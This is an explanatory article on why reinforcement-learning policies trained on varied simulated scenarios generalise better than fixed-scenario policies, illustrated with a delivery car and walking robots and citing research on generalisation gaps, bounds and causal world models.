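# Why policies trained on varied simulated episodes generalise better than policies trained on fixed scenarios

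## What it means for a trained policy to generalise

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action, receives a number that scores the result, called the reward, and observes again. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and today it is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. Training means running many episodes, mostly in a simulator, and adjusting the policy to raise its average return. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) adds a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive, which encourages the agent to collect them sooner.

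Suppose two teams each train a simulated car to deliver parcels. In each episode, the car has to take a parcel from a depot to an address. A prompt delivery without scrapes earns close to 100 points, delays and scrapes lower the score, and a parcel that never arrives earns next to nothing. One team trains its car on the same trip every time, with the same streets, the same parked van and the same dry road. The other team has the simulator generate a new trip for every episode. Given enough practice, both cars will probably do well in training. Generalisation is about how well each car does on a trip it has never driven.

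Even the car with only one trip can reach a new state, for instance by skidding half a metre off its usual line. Murphy distinguishes a new state in a familiar environment from a new environment, which is the kind of novelty that matters here. The test is also zero-shot, meaning that the policy gets no further training in the new environment. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, defend that condition on practical grounds. Current algorithms often need too many trials, and too many dangerous ones, to learn on the street, and every later change to the policy would probably require repeating the safety checks.

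### A family of scenarios

The usual formal description starts from the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a distribution over starting states. One such process describes one scenario. To describe many, researchers add a variable c, called the context, which specifies everything that differs between scenarios. For the delivery car, c holds the map, the grip of the road, the address and the behaviour of the other drivers. Each value of c defines one ordinary decision problem, and different entries of c affect different parts of that problem. The address changes the reward, the district changes the starting state, fog changes what the camera shows, and ice changes how the car responds to braking.

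A distribution p(c) states how likely each scenario is. Write R(π, c) for the average return of policy π over repeated episodes in scenario c (an average, because chance can enter even a single scenario, through sensor noise for example). The goal is then a policy with a high value of

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

that is, the return in each scenario, weighted by how often the scenario comes up. Training on one fixed trip is the special case in which p(c) gives that trip probability 1.

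A policy can have a high average score and still fail in rare conditions. If 95% of trips are on dry roads and 5% on ice, a policy that scores 90 on dry roads and 0 on ice has J = 85.5. Whoever chooses p(c) decides how much the icy trips count towards J.

Generalisation also depends on whether the policy can observe c. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a toy case with two contexts and two actions, where the right action in one context is wrong in the other. Similarly, if the car's address lies to the left of a junction in half the episodes and to the right in the other half, a policy that doesn't receive the address can't do better than chance there, however many trips it practises. So the car must get the address as an input. Road grip is different because the car can estimate it by braking and observing how much it slides. Kirk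 and colleagues let the policy use everything it has observed so far in the episode, so working out the grip along the way still counts as zero-shot. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025) relies on this kind of inference to race unseen vehicles with a single policy. Its agents don't observe c at test time and have to infer it, for instance from their own recent history.

A limitation of the formalism is that c cannot change during an episode. Biedenkapp objects that real conditions do change midway, as when a robot steps off a paved path onto grass or its battery runs down. If the weather changes during a drive, for example, the simplest fix is to treat it as part of the state and keep only what stays constant in c.

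### The generalisation gap

Training usually draws on a limited number of scenarios, c₁ to c_N, and what it pushes up is the average return on those. The generalisation gap is that average minus the average on scenarios the policy has not met:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R(\pi, c_i) \; - \; \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\text{test}}(c)}\left[R(\pi, c)\right]$$

The two terms can differ even when the training scenarios come from the test distribution. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this to the limited number of training scenarios, N, because a policy that maximises the first term typically overfits, doing well on those N scenarios at the expense of the rest.

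Here are some invented returns for three delivery cars, each tested on the same four held-out trips.

| Policy | Average on its training trips | Trip A | Trip B | Trip C | Trip D | Average on A to D | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on one fixed trip | 95 | 60 | 10 | 35 | 15 | 30 | 65 |
| Trained on a new trip each time | 84 | 85 | 70 | 80 | 77 | 78 | 6 |
| Random steering and braking | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

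The fixed-trip car ranks first on training return alone, but a car that steers at random ranks first if only the gap counts. Kirk and colleagues point out this flaw in the measure, since a policy that is equally bad everywhere has no gap. The gap also depends on how hard the test is. If trips A to D were replaced with four short, empty ones on which the fixed-trip car scores 90, its gap would fall from 65 to 5 without any change to the car.

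Kirk and colleagues therefore put the held-out return first and use the gap as a supplement, to break ties or where predictability matters more than the highest expected score. They might prefer a method with a somewhat lower test return and a much smaller gap, because its performance in a new setting is less likely to differ from its performance in training. That is a good reason when the new setting differs from the test. If the held-out trips resemble the streets the car will drive, a policy that scores 78 on them is better than one that scores 75, whatever their gaps.

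Returns from different scenarios may not be comparable, since a long trip takes more time than a short one even when the driving is perfect. In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by counting successes. A heavier torso changes how much energy a simulated walking robot uses, and therefore its reward, but the goal of walking 20 metres stays the same. For the car, success could similarly be defined as delivering the parcel within half an hour without a collision, provided half an hour is a fair limit for every trip.

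### Same distribution, outside it, and the real world

A tester who reports that a policy "generalises" may have run any of three quite different tests.

The mildest test of generalisation uses new scenarios from the training distribution. The simulator that generated the training trips generates more, and the car drives those. A good result shows that the policy doesn't depend on having seen the particular trips it trained on, and it gives an estimate of the average return on trips from that simulator. The test doesn't cover trips the simulator never produces. Kirk and colleagues call this generalisation only in a weak sense, but would still make it the field's standard test.

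How well a test measures generalisation depends on what the tester holds out. Simulators take a random seed, a number that fixes all their random choices. In some, the seed determines the entire level, so a new seed gives a new scenario. In others, it changes only the sensor noise, so a car tested on a new seed drives the same trip past the same van. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, advises holding out scenarios as well as seeds, with examples from communication networks such as high-load days and link failures. It also recommends using different distributions for training, validation and final testing, which is a harder test.

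A harder test of generalisation uses scenarios from outside the training distribution. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) takes this to mean that the training and test distributions have different supports, where the support is the set of contexts a distribution can produce. A change in frequency alone doesn't meet that standard. If rain falls on 1% of training trips and 40% of test trips, the support is the same, but a policy that has rarely seen rain may still do badly.

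How far a test lies outside the training conditions is easiest to describe one axis of variation at a time. If a car trains on roads with friction coefficients from 0.3 to 0.4 and from 0.7 to 0.9, a test at 0.55 is interpolation, because the value is new but lies between values the car has practised. A test at 0.1, on ice, is extrapolation. Packer and colleagues instead use "interpolation" for tests whose values come from the same range as training, which is a milder test. Their scheme is still useful, and gives each simulated task a fixed, a random and an extreme version. For the joints of one robot, friction is 0.8 in the fixed version, anywhere from 0.5 to 1.1 in the random version, and either 0.2 to 0.5 or 1.1 to 1.4 in the extreme version. The random version represents conditions in which gathering training data is feasible, and the extreme version represents edge cases that a policy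 has to handle in use without having trained on them.

When environments vary along two or more axes, a policy can also be tested on combinations of values it has met only separately, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. In their example, friction varies from 0.5 to 1 during training while gravity stays at 1, and gravity varies from 0.5 to 1 while friction stays at 1. Training therefore includes a friction of 0.5 and a gravity of 0.5, but never both at once. Driving on a wet road at night would be a similar test for a policy trained only on wet roads by day and dry roads by night.

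Kirk and colleagues also rank these tests by likely difficulty. Interpolation along an ordered axis, such as friction, is the easiest. New combinations of unordered properties, such as types of vehicle, are harder, and extrapolation along an ordered axis is harder still. A new value of an unordered property, such as the first tram the car has met, is the hardest. For extrapolation in general, they see no reason to expect standard methods to produce the right behaviour unless the designer supplies prior knowledge or the policy can adapt as it goes.

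A good result outside the training distribution is evidence only about the axis the tester varied, and only as far as the tester varied it. Success at a friction of 0.2 doesn't show that a policy can handle trams. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, points out that cross-validation, the routine practice of testing on held-back data, can't reveal whether a model withstands a shift that its developer did not foresee and include in the test. The tester also can't choose to test on an icy road if a single seed controls everything about a level. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such a generator permits little beyond changing the number of training levels, and they recommend simulators that also expose the individual settings.

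Last comes the real world. Formally it is just another set of contexts outside the training distribution, but nobody has a complete list of the axes along which it differs. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two quantities here. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference in one policy's expected return between them:

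$$G_{\text{perf}}(\pi) = \left| J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right|$$

The reality gap never closes entirely, because every simulator simplifies the real world. For example, few simulators model batteries, so a real motor may deliver less torque than the simulated one. The performance gap can still be small if the policy works despite these differences. It can also be large for a policy with excellent simulated scores, since training may produce behaviour that scores well only because of an error in the simulator. If simulated pedestrians always step back from the kerb, a car that never slows down for them will still earn a high return.

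Real trials are expensive, so developers would like to use simulated scores in their place. To test whether this works, Aljalbout and colleagues describe running several policies in both settings and computing the correlation between the two sets of scores. If the correlation is near +1, policies that do better in the simulator tend to do better on the street. An improvement in simulation does little to predict real performance when the correlation is near 0, so developers have to validate most changes on the physical machine. Even a real trial supports claims only about conditions like its own, and twenty dry afternoons in one suburb cover a narrow range of conditions.

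### Why researchers came to the question late

In most of machine learning, researchers routinely test models on data kept out of training. In reinforcement learning, however, the best-known benchmarks were Atari console games and a set of simulated bodies in the physics engine MuJoCo, and Kirk and colleagues note that researchers using either one evaluated a policy in exactly the environment where it had trained. When training and test scenarios are identical, the generalisation gap is zero by definition, so these evaluations could not show how well a policy generalised.

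Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues explained the reasoning behind this habit in their 2011 paper *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. A simulator supplies unlimited fresh data, so every evaluation can use some, and overfitting to data was therefore typically not a concern in the field. They were more concerned about designers who tune an algorithm to one benchmark. At the extreme, a program that already stores the best policy for that benchmark will outscore any program that actually learns. They proposed evaluating on many environments drawn from a distribution, much like the p(c) above. But fresh data protects a policy from overfitting only if it comes from fresh scenarios, and a million episodes of one delivery trip all contain the same van outside number 14.

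Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) observed in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that researchers made less use of regularisation, the standard techniques against overfitting, presumably because it has no visible benefit when the training and test sets are the same. Procgen, a later suite of games with algorithmically generated levels, separates the two sets. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) called testing on the training set "repetition" and described it as the weakest form of generalisation. They also use "interpolation" and "extrapolation", but with different meanings. Interpolation concerns states that the policy could reach but normally doesn't, and extrapolation concerns valid states that no policy could reach from the usual start.

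Training and testing a policy in one environment is fine if it will be used only there. Whiteson and colleagues distinguish fitting, which is specialising in the conditions a system is meant for, from overfitting, which is specialising in the evaluation at the expense of those conditions. A shuttle that will only ever drive one closed loop should fit that loop. A delivery car has to handle more kinds of trips than anyone can list, so any p(c) in its simulator is an approximation. Whiteson and colleagues warn that a system can do well across the approximation and poorly in the real conditions.

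## Why a policy trained on few scenarios comes to depend on their details

At least three different policies would score close to 100 on the delivery car's single practice trip. One steers by the road edges and obstacles in view. Another turns left when it reaches the parked van, because the turning happens to be there on this trip. A third makes no use of the camera and replays a fixed list of steering and braking commands. All three earn the same return, and training compares policies only by their return, so it doesn't favour the first policy over the others.

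Replaying a fixed list of actions works surprisingly well in a simulator that runs the same way every time. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) cites 2015 results in which an algorithm called Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Brute searches for a good sequence of actions without using the screen image. Its sequences fail after a small disturbance, but an evaluation on the undisturbed game doesn't reveal that.

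Dependence on accidental cues is harder to spot, because the policy does respond to what it observes. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the reward depends on how far the character has run to the right. The timer on the scoreboard and the clouds were among the parts of the image that most influenced the agents' actions. An agent that could see only the scoreboard still reached the target training reward of 5,000. When the researchers covered the scoreboard during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another, with a standard deviation of about 40 between runs. The scoreboard therefore did some harm, but test rewards stayed far below 5,000 without it.

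A policy that relies on details of its training levels can do worse on other levels than a policy that acts at random. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on one level of the game Zelda scored near the maximum on that level but often below a random policy on others. Training on four levels raised the test scores only slightly.

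### How each new scenario removes cues

Suppose 20 irrelevant cues predict the right action on the car's first trip: the van, a red door, the shadow of a tree and so on. Suppose also that each further random trip breaks any given cue with probability 1/2, meaning that a policy relying on that cue would now do the wrong thing and lose return. After k more trips, the expected number of surviving cues is

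$$20 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k$$

which is 10 after one trip, about 0.6 after five, and 20/1024, or about 0.02, after ten. A general driving skill survives all of these trips, so by then it has little competition from single cues.

The number of cues at the start has little effect on how many trips are needed. The expected number of remaining cues falls to 0.02 after 10 further trips if there are 20 cues at the start, and after 26 if there are about a million (2²⁰). How often the generator breaks a cue matters far more. If it breaks a given cue with probability 1/100 on each trip, 18 of the 20 cues are expected to remain after ten trips, and reaching 0.02 takes nearly 700 trips.

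Training does not correct a policy's reliance on a cue that the generator never varies. If every address in the simulator is on the right-hand side of the street, a policy that always stops at the right-hand kerb gets full reward, even over a million trips. Adding more scenarios from the same generator does not fix this. When the policy pursues such a cue instead of the goal itself, the result is called goal misgeneralisation.

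Real policies can also rely partly on a cue. Song and colleagues show this with a linear policy that receives some features that matter in every level and others specific to one level. With a single training level, the policy can put a weight α on the first kind and 1 − α on the second, and any α gives the same actions in that level. In a simplified one-step version, they prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, can't remove the level-specific part. In their experiments, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of irrelevant inputs, which is a reason to expect a larger gap with camera images than with a short list of positions and speeds.

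### Memorising scenarios one at a time

The count above assumes that a policy uses the same cue everywhere. A large network can instead recognise each training scenario and store what to do in it. It could turn at the van on one trip and at the red door on the next. If a cue fails on a new training trip, the network can store that trip as an exception, so the trip doesn't rule out the policy.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues tested how well agents could memorise their training scenarios. The agents collected objects in small mazes. In the training mazes, the researchers flipped the sign of each object's reward with a fixed probability, and kept the same flips whenever a maze came up again. At a probability of 1/2, an object's appearance carries no information about its value, so agents can score well in training only by memorising. Agents with small training sets still scored close to the optimum.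 Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes, where the networks began to run out of capacity, agents earned clearly more in training than an untrained agent would. With ordinary rewards, agents reached the optimal training reward with either 10 or 10,000 training mazes, but those with 10 did badly on new mazes.

Researchers often add noise to guard against agents replaying fixed action sequences, for instance by starting the agent in a random place or making it repeat its previous action a quarter of the time. In the same experiments, agents trained with such noise could still memorise the random rewards, and adding noise only at evaluation didn't reliably expose the agents that had. For the delivery car, a gust of wind on the usual trip would stop a fixed list of commands from working, but the policy could still rely on the van being outside number 14.

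Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, ran a related test on simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. They divided the possible states into three regions and, with some probability, multiplied the reward in each region by a random number between −1 and 1 that depended on the random seed. With one training seed, the policy learned the random reward. With 100 seeds, it mostly ignored the random part and learned the true reward, but performance collapsed when they randomised every region. Their explanation is that the network lacked the capacity to memorise 100 different reward patterns. The pole task is rather forgiving, since a policy that seeks almost any positive reward will also keep the pole up, but they saw the same pattern with a simulated arm throwing a ball.

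Variety therefore helps in two ways: it makes incidental cues unreliable and the scenarios harder to memorise. How easily a network memorises scenarios also depends on its size and how it learns. Lyle traces some of the memorisation in deep reinforcement learning to the beginning of training, when the network has to fit predictions of future reward that have little structure. One remedy is distillation, in which a fresh network learns to imitate the finished policy and so never has to fit those early targets. *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) proves a generalisation bound for this procedure under certain assumptions. The bound supports combining several distilled networks and using as much data from the training environments as possible, which is useful when a team can't get more scenarios.

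### A bound on the generalisation gap

Statistical learning theory turns the idea of ruling out wrong policies into a guarantee. Let Π be a finite set of policies from which training selects one, and let |Π| be the number of policies in it. Scale the returns to lie between 0 and 1, and draw n training scenarios independently from p(c). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy in Π satisfies

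$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi, c_i) - \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, c)\right] \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The derivation starts with Hoeffding's inequality, which applies to one policy fixed in advance. The probability that the policy's average over n scenarios exceeds its true average by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Training compares many policies, though, and tends to pick one whose average over the training scenarios is higher than its true average. The probability that at least one of the |Π| policies exceeds its true average by more than ε is at most |Π| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound.

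With 2²⁰ policies and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 0.29 at n = 100 and 0.029 at n = 10,000. On the delivery car's 100-point scale, a car that averages 90 over 100 training trips is guaranteed an average of only about 61 on new trips, but one that averages 90 over 10,000 training trips is guaranteed about 87. Using 100 times as many scenarios makes the bound ten times smaller. As with the cues, the bound depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

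Here n is the number of scenarios, not episodes. For a single trip, the formula gives a bound of 2.9, which is uninformative because the gap can't exceed 1. The scenarios must also be independent, so ten near-copies of one street count for much less than ten independent scenarios. Most importantly, the expectation on the left is over the same p(c) that produced the training scenarios, so a guarantee for dry roads doesn't extend to ice, however large n is.

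For neural networks the bound is usually too loose to be useful. A network with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, so ln|Π| is about 22 million, and guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would require about 1.1 billion scenarios. The guarantee has to cover every setting, including those that memorise everything, but training may rarely reach those. Song and colleagues give evidence that the way training searches the settings matters. When they added extra linear layers to a linear policy, the gap shrank even though the set of policies it could express stayed the same. A network's size is therefore a poor guide to how badly it will overfit.

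They also discuss Rademacher complexity, a finer measure that replaces the count of policies, |Π|. Each training level is given a random plus or minus sign, and the measure reflects how well the best-matching policy in the set can earn high returns on the plus levels and low returns on the minus levels. A set that can do this well can fit accidental details of the training levels. If the levels differ only in irrelevant background, and each policy in the set ignores the background and earns the same return on every level, the measure is zero. Rademacher complexity describes the problem better than |Π| but is difficult to calculate for a real network.

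Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, made the counting approach informative for one kind of large model by counting only what training changed. They used reinforcement learning to improve a language model with 4 billion parameters on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. Each prompt plays the role of a scenario. They compressed the change to the model into very few bits, and that number of bits replaces the logarithm of |Π|. An update of 7,000 bits, which is less than a kilobyte, would add a penalty of about 0.07 with 440,000 prompts. Using about 440,000 to 2.5 million training prompts, they guaranteed accuracies within 6 to 11 percentage points of those they measured. A less compressed update to the same model gave no useful guarantee. The result applies to the compressed model,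 it starts from a model that had already learned a great deal, and it too requires new prompts to come from the training distribution.

In a simulator, an easier way to get a guarantee is to test the policy on scenarios held out of training. If the policy is final before the test, |Π| is 1, and 100 held-out trips limit the overestimate to about 0.12 at δ = 0.05, whatever the size of the network. Zhu and colleagues apply the same fact to new distributions, where the penalty for complexity disappears if there are labelled examples from the new distribution that were not used to choose the model.

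The number of scenarios appears in a similar way when a policy learns from recorded data instead of its own trials. *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives a term √(ln 𝒩 / n), where n is the number of environments and 𝒩 is roughly the number of distinct policies after merging near-duplicates. A second term depends on how well the recordings cover what a good policy would do, and adding environments doesn't necessarily reduce it.

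Wang and colleagues also show that varied data can mislead if the recordings aren't labelled by environment, because they then look like recordings from a single, average environment. In their example with two environments and three actions, the recordings suggest that either outer action always gives a reward of 1 and the middle one gives 0. A policy based on this gets an average reward of 0 across the two environments, while always choosing the middle action would get 0.5. A delivery company that pools driving logs from several cities should therefore keep each log labelled with its city.

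### When a fully observed task becomes partly hidden

The bound concerns how far a policy's return falls on new scenarios, but it doesn't show that the policy with the best training return is the one to aim for. In *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue that with limited training scenarios it often isn't, even when the test scenarios come from the same distribution.

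Their example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time in every zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map at the entrance. After enough practice, the robot reads the maps of all its training zoos perfectly, so it learns to use the map because that works more often than peeking in each of them. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, peeking would have been better, even though it was second best in every training zoo.

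The robot can see everything in this task, including where the otters are on the map, but it doesn't know how to read an unfamiliar map. Ghosh and colleagues model this as a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of the state. They start from a probability distribution over the environments consistent with what the agent met in training. Each episode takes place in a single environment drawn at random from this distribution. The agent observes its situation as usual, but not which environment it is in. They call this the epistemic POMDP because the hidden part reflects the agent's lack of knowledge. If the initial beliefs behind the distribution are right, a policy's expected return at test time equals its expected return in this POMDP.

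In a second example, an agent must name the object in a picture and may keep guessing, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. It learns every picture in training, so a policy that always gives the same answer to the same picture is optimal there. On a new picture, such a policy may repeat one wrong answer until the episode ends. Suppose the correct label for a new picture is "shirt" with probability 0.7, "coat" with 0.2 and "dress" with 0.1, and the episode allows 20 guesses. Always answering "shirt" loses 6 points on average, while trying the labels in order of probability loses 0.4. A policy without memory can't keep track of what it has tried, so its best option is to guess at random with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which loses about 1.6.

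So the best policy for new scenarios generally uses what has happened so far in the episode or, if it has no memory, some randomness. Ordinary training on a few scenarios does not reward a policy for learning either. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal in one of the candidate environments can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best policy for the POMDP. Policies trained with a general-purpose bonus for randomness can do just as badly, because they are random in familiar situations as well as unfamiliar ones. For the delivery car, slowing down at a blind corner prevents a collision on a new street, but if the car has memorised its training streets, slowing down there only loses it a few points on every trip.

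More training scenarios shrink the set of environments that fit the evidence. Once a single policy is optimal in all the remaining environments, uncertainty about which one the agent is in no longer matters. Until then, the training method can try to account for that uncertainty. Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises them for disagreeing. With 200 training levels per game from Procgen, LEEP beat PPO, a standard method, on new levels in three of four games and matched it in the fourth. In a maze game with only 50 levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, and LEEP avoided this. Some of the improvement came from using an ensemble, even without the penalty. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that LEEP is a crude approximation to the POMDP, so these results support the diagnosis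 less directly than the picture-guessing example does.

### What a robust policy must have learned

A policy that can't succeed using accidental cues must rely on something else. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that copes with enough different changes must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment, which describes which variables influence which, and with what probabilities.

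The measure of success is regret, the difference between the best achievable expected score and the agent's own. A change, such as salting a bridge, is an intervention that sets or transforms one variable without regard to the others. Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability p and another happens the rest of the time.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. In an invented example, a dispatcher program sends a car over a bridge or on a detour before anyone can see the bridge. The bridge scores 1 if it is clear and 0 if it is icy, and the detour always scores 0.6, so the bridge is the better choice when the chance of ice is below 0.4. Ice forms on 10% of nights without frost. A tester forces frost on a fraction p of nights, gives the program the value of p, and raises it slowly. If an optimal program switches to the detour at p = 0.5, the chance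 of ice given frost, q, must satisfy 0.5q + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.4, so q = 0.7. The program never outputs q, but the tester can infer it because the program's decisions depend on it.

With enough mixtures, the same method recovers the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences the score. If the agent has a small regret instead of none, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret, and the method may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximate causal model is enough to work out low-regret policies.

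The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of such interventions, on all the relevant variables.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities, so that there is something to adapt to.
- The agent's decision doesn't change the variables that determine its score, which excludes ordinary sequential tasks such as driving.
- The environment isn't one of a few finely tuned exceptions in which a variable never affects the expected score.

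In the proof, the agent is also told which change has occurred. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because an agent that copes without this information could ignore it.

None of this shows that training on varied scenarios produces a causal model. Richens and Everitt say that an incentive to learn one doesn't guarantee learning it, and that learning it is impossible if the training data don't determine the causal structure. If two variables always occur together, for instance, the data may not show which causes which. The theorem also doesn't apply to a car that averages 84 over a generator's trips, because that average doesn't show low regret under every intervention. Even the theorem implies only that the policy carries the same information as a causal model, not that the network contains a separate model that it uses. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from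 Few Training Contexts* draws a related conclusion for small training sets, calling the problem impossible without enough structure and prior information.

Later theorems relax some of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, extend the result to agents whose actions affect their environment, which brings in tasks like driving. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a single environment and vary the goals instead. Their agent can reach goals made of up to n steps in sequence, with a success probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible. For n above 1, its policy then determines each transition probability P of the environment to within

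$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The error is at most about 0.11 for P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1. They prove that nothing useful about the transitions can be recovered from agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. They assume a finite, fully observed environment whose rules don't change. Only the goals vary, so the result is about a car that can reach any address in one city, and doesn't show how that car would do in another.

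Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, requires low regret only on average, rather than on every goal, and allows randomised policies. He proves that an agent that sees only part of the state needs a memory that separates situations with clearly different futures, provided its goals depend on the difference. He points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test. For example, a car whose destinations are all on the right-hand side of the street can have zero regret without learning to find an address on the left.

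## Local optima and the order of training scenarios

The theorems above show what a policy must have learned if it copes with many situations, but not whether training will find such a policy. Training adjusts a network in small steps, each meant to raise the average return, so it can get stuck in a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change improves even though a very different policy would do better. For example, a simulated walker that shuffles on its knees may fall whenever it tries to stand, so every small change towards walking upright lowers its return.

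Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, argue that varied training can help with local optima. They suggest that a range of difficulties can guide learning towards behaviour it would be unlikely to find in a narrower setting. They also suspect that many brittle gaits are a kind of overfitting, and that varied terrain widens the difference in return between brittle and robust gaits.

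Varied training scenarios may help in three separate ways. Variation may change which policy scores best. Practice on easy scenarios may give a policy skills that it needs for hard ones. Averaging over scenarios may also smooth the objective, so that small improvements raise the return more often. Experiments directly support the first two explanations. The third is plausible, but neither Heess and colleagues nor the later studies of how to choose training scenarios test it.

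### Two gaits on five terrains

Here are invented returns for a walker with a brittle gait and a walker with a robust one.

| Gait | Flat ground | Rubble | Ice | Slope | Steps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brittle | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Robust | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

On flat ground, the brittle gait scores 0.02 higher than the robust one, so training there slightly favours it. The robust gait scores 0.50 higher over all five terrains.

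The brittle gait scores higher on flat ground, but the robust gait has the higher average score once slightly more than 3% of training episodes take place on other terrain. Across the other four terrains, the brittle gait averages 0.25 and the robust gait 0.88. If a fraction q of the episodes is divided equally among those terrains, the overall averages are 1 − 0.75q for the brittle gait and 0.98 − 0.10q for the robust gait, which are equal when q is about 0.03.

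But this only compares two finished gaits. Suppose that training has already reached the brittle gait, and that every gait partway between the two averages about 0.35, because a walker that half lifts its feet keeps tripping. Small changes then lower the return from 0.40 before they can raise it to 0.90, so training stays at the brittle gait even though the other gait has a higher average return on the training distribution.

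Varying the training scenarios might remove a barrier to learning by smoothing the average return. Suppose a walker can jump to height x, and earns 1 if it clears a hurdle and 0 if it doesn't. With a single hurdle of height 1, improving x from 0.3 to 0.4 leaves the return at 0, so training has no signal that favours higher jumps. If hurdle heights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average return is exactly x, and the same improvement raises it from 0.3 to 0.4. The range has to include low hurdles, because with heights between 0.9 and 1 the average return would still be 0 for any x below 0.9.

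Averaging can also create local optima. Suppose a car has to pass an obstacle on the left in half of its episodes and on the right in the other half, and can't observe which side is required. Each kind of episode has a single best steering angle, but the average return over both kinds has two peaks, separated by angles at which the car hits the obstacle. So an average over scenarios is not always easier to optimise than a single scenario.

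### Hurdles in rising order

Heess and colleagues trained three simulated bodies. The planar walker has two legs and six powered joints, and it cannot move sideways. The quadruped has eight powered joints, and the humanoid has 21. The simulator generated a new course for every episode from hurdles, gaps, slalom walls, uneven ground, and platforms that a body could jump onto or crouch under. The policy received the state of the body and the heights of the terrain ahead. It processed these two inputs in separate parts of the network, and learned much faster this way than with a single fully connected network.

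The reward was mainly for moving forward. For the quadruped, the reward at each step was

$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u \rVert^2$$

where v_x is forward speed, n_z runs from 1 when the body is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and u is the set of motor torques. No term mentions jumping or climbing. The walker's reward gave more help with posture, since it included a penalty for holding the torso above or below a set height. The researchers kept the reward for each body the same on every terrain.

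The walker consistently learned, across random seeds, to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to climb some obstacles and walk around others. A simple reward can therefore produce such skills on terrain that requires them, but these results don't show whether the terrain had to be varied, because a body can't learn to jump hurdles on a course without hurdles.

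Heess and colleagues trained a walker on two kinds of hurdle course. One had low and high hurdles in random order, and the other had hurdles that became gradually higher along the course. During training, they tested the walker on separate courses with low hurdles and with high ones, and the policy trained on rising hurdles improved faster on both.

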